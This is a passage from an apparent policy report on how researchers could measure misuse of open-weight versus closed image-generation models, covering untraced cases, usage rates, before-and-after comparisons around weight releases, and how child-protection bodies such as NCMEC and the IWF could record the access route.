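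They would also have to report the cases they could not trace. Suppose they trace 300 of 1,000 cases to open-weight models and 100 to closed ones, and cannot trace the other 600. The true share for open-weight models could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

To compare the risks of open-weight and closed models, the researchers would need to know how much people use each. Suppose they trace every case in another sample, 750 to open-weight models and 250 to closed ones. If people made equal numbers of images with both, the rate of misuse per image would be three times as high for open-weight models. If people made ten times as many images with closed models, it would be 30 times as high. Hosts know how many images their services produce, but nobody has this figure for open models. Downloads are a poor substitute, since one copy may produce no images or a million, so researchers would have to estimate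 use from surveys and app traffic. The study should report total cases as well as rates, because even a low rate of misuse can harm many people if a service is large enough.

Neither measure shows what would have happened if access had been different. To estimate this, researchers could compare cases before and after a developer publishes a model's weights or a platform restricts access. Suppose analysts trace 200 images a month to a model while it is hosted and 500 a month after its weights become public. Over the same period, images from other models rise from 300 to 450 because analysts are searching more widely. At the same rate of increase, the first model's count would have reached 300, so the release is associated with 200 extra images a month. People who switched from other models may have made some of these, so researchers should also check whether the total for all models rose by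 more than the wider search would explain.

A staged release would offer the cleanest comparison, because the same model is first hosted and then open. Analysts would need to start counting incidents before the weights became public, search the same sites for the same number of hours each month, and keep the same labelling rules. They could also survey victims repeatedly to check whether changes in the counts reflected a real change in abuse.

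For CSAM, only the police and organisations with legal authority, such as the IWF and NCMEC, could examine the images. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn in January 2026 that it was in the early stages of rebuilding its reporting system to collect more detail, but that companies would still decide how much to tell it. A form with separate fields for the model, the access route and the evidence for each would help. The organisations could then publish totals for each access route without naming the models, so offenders would not learn which work best.
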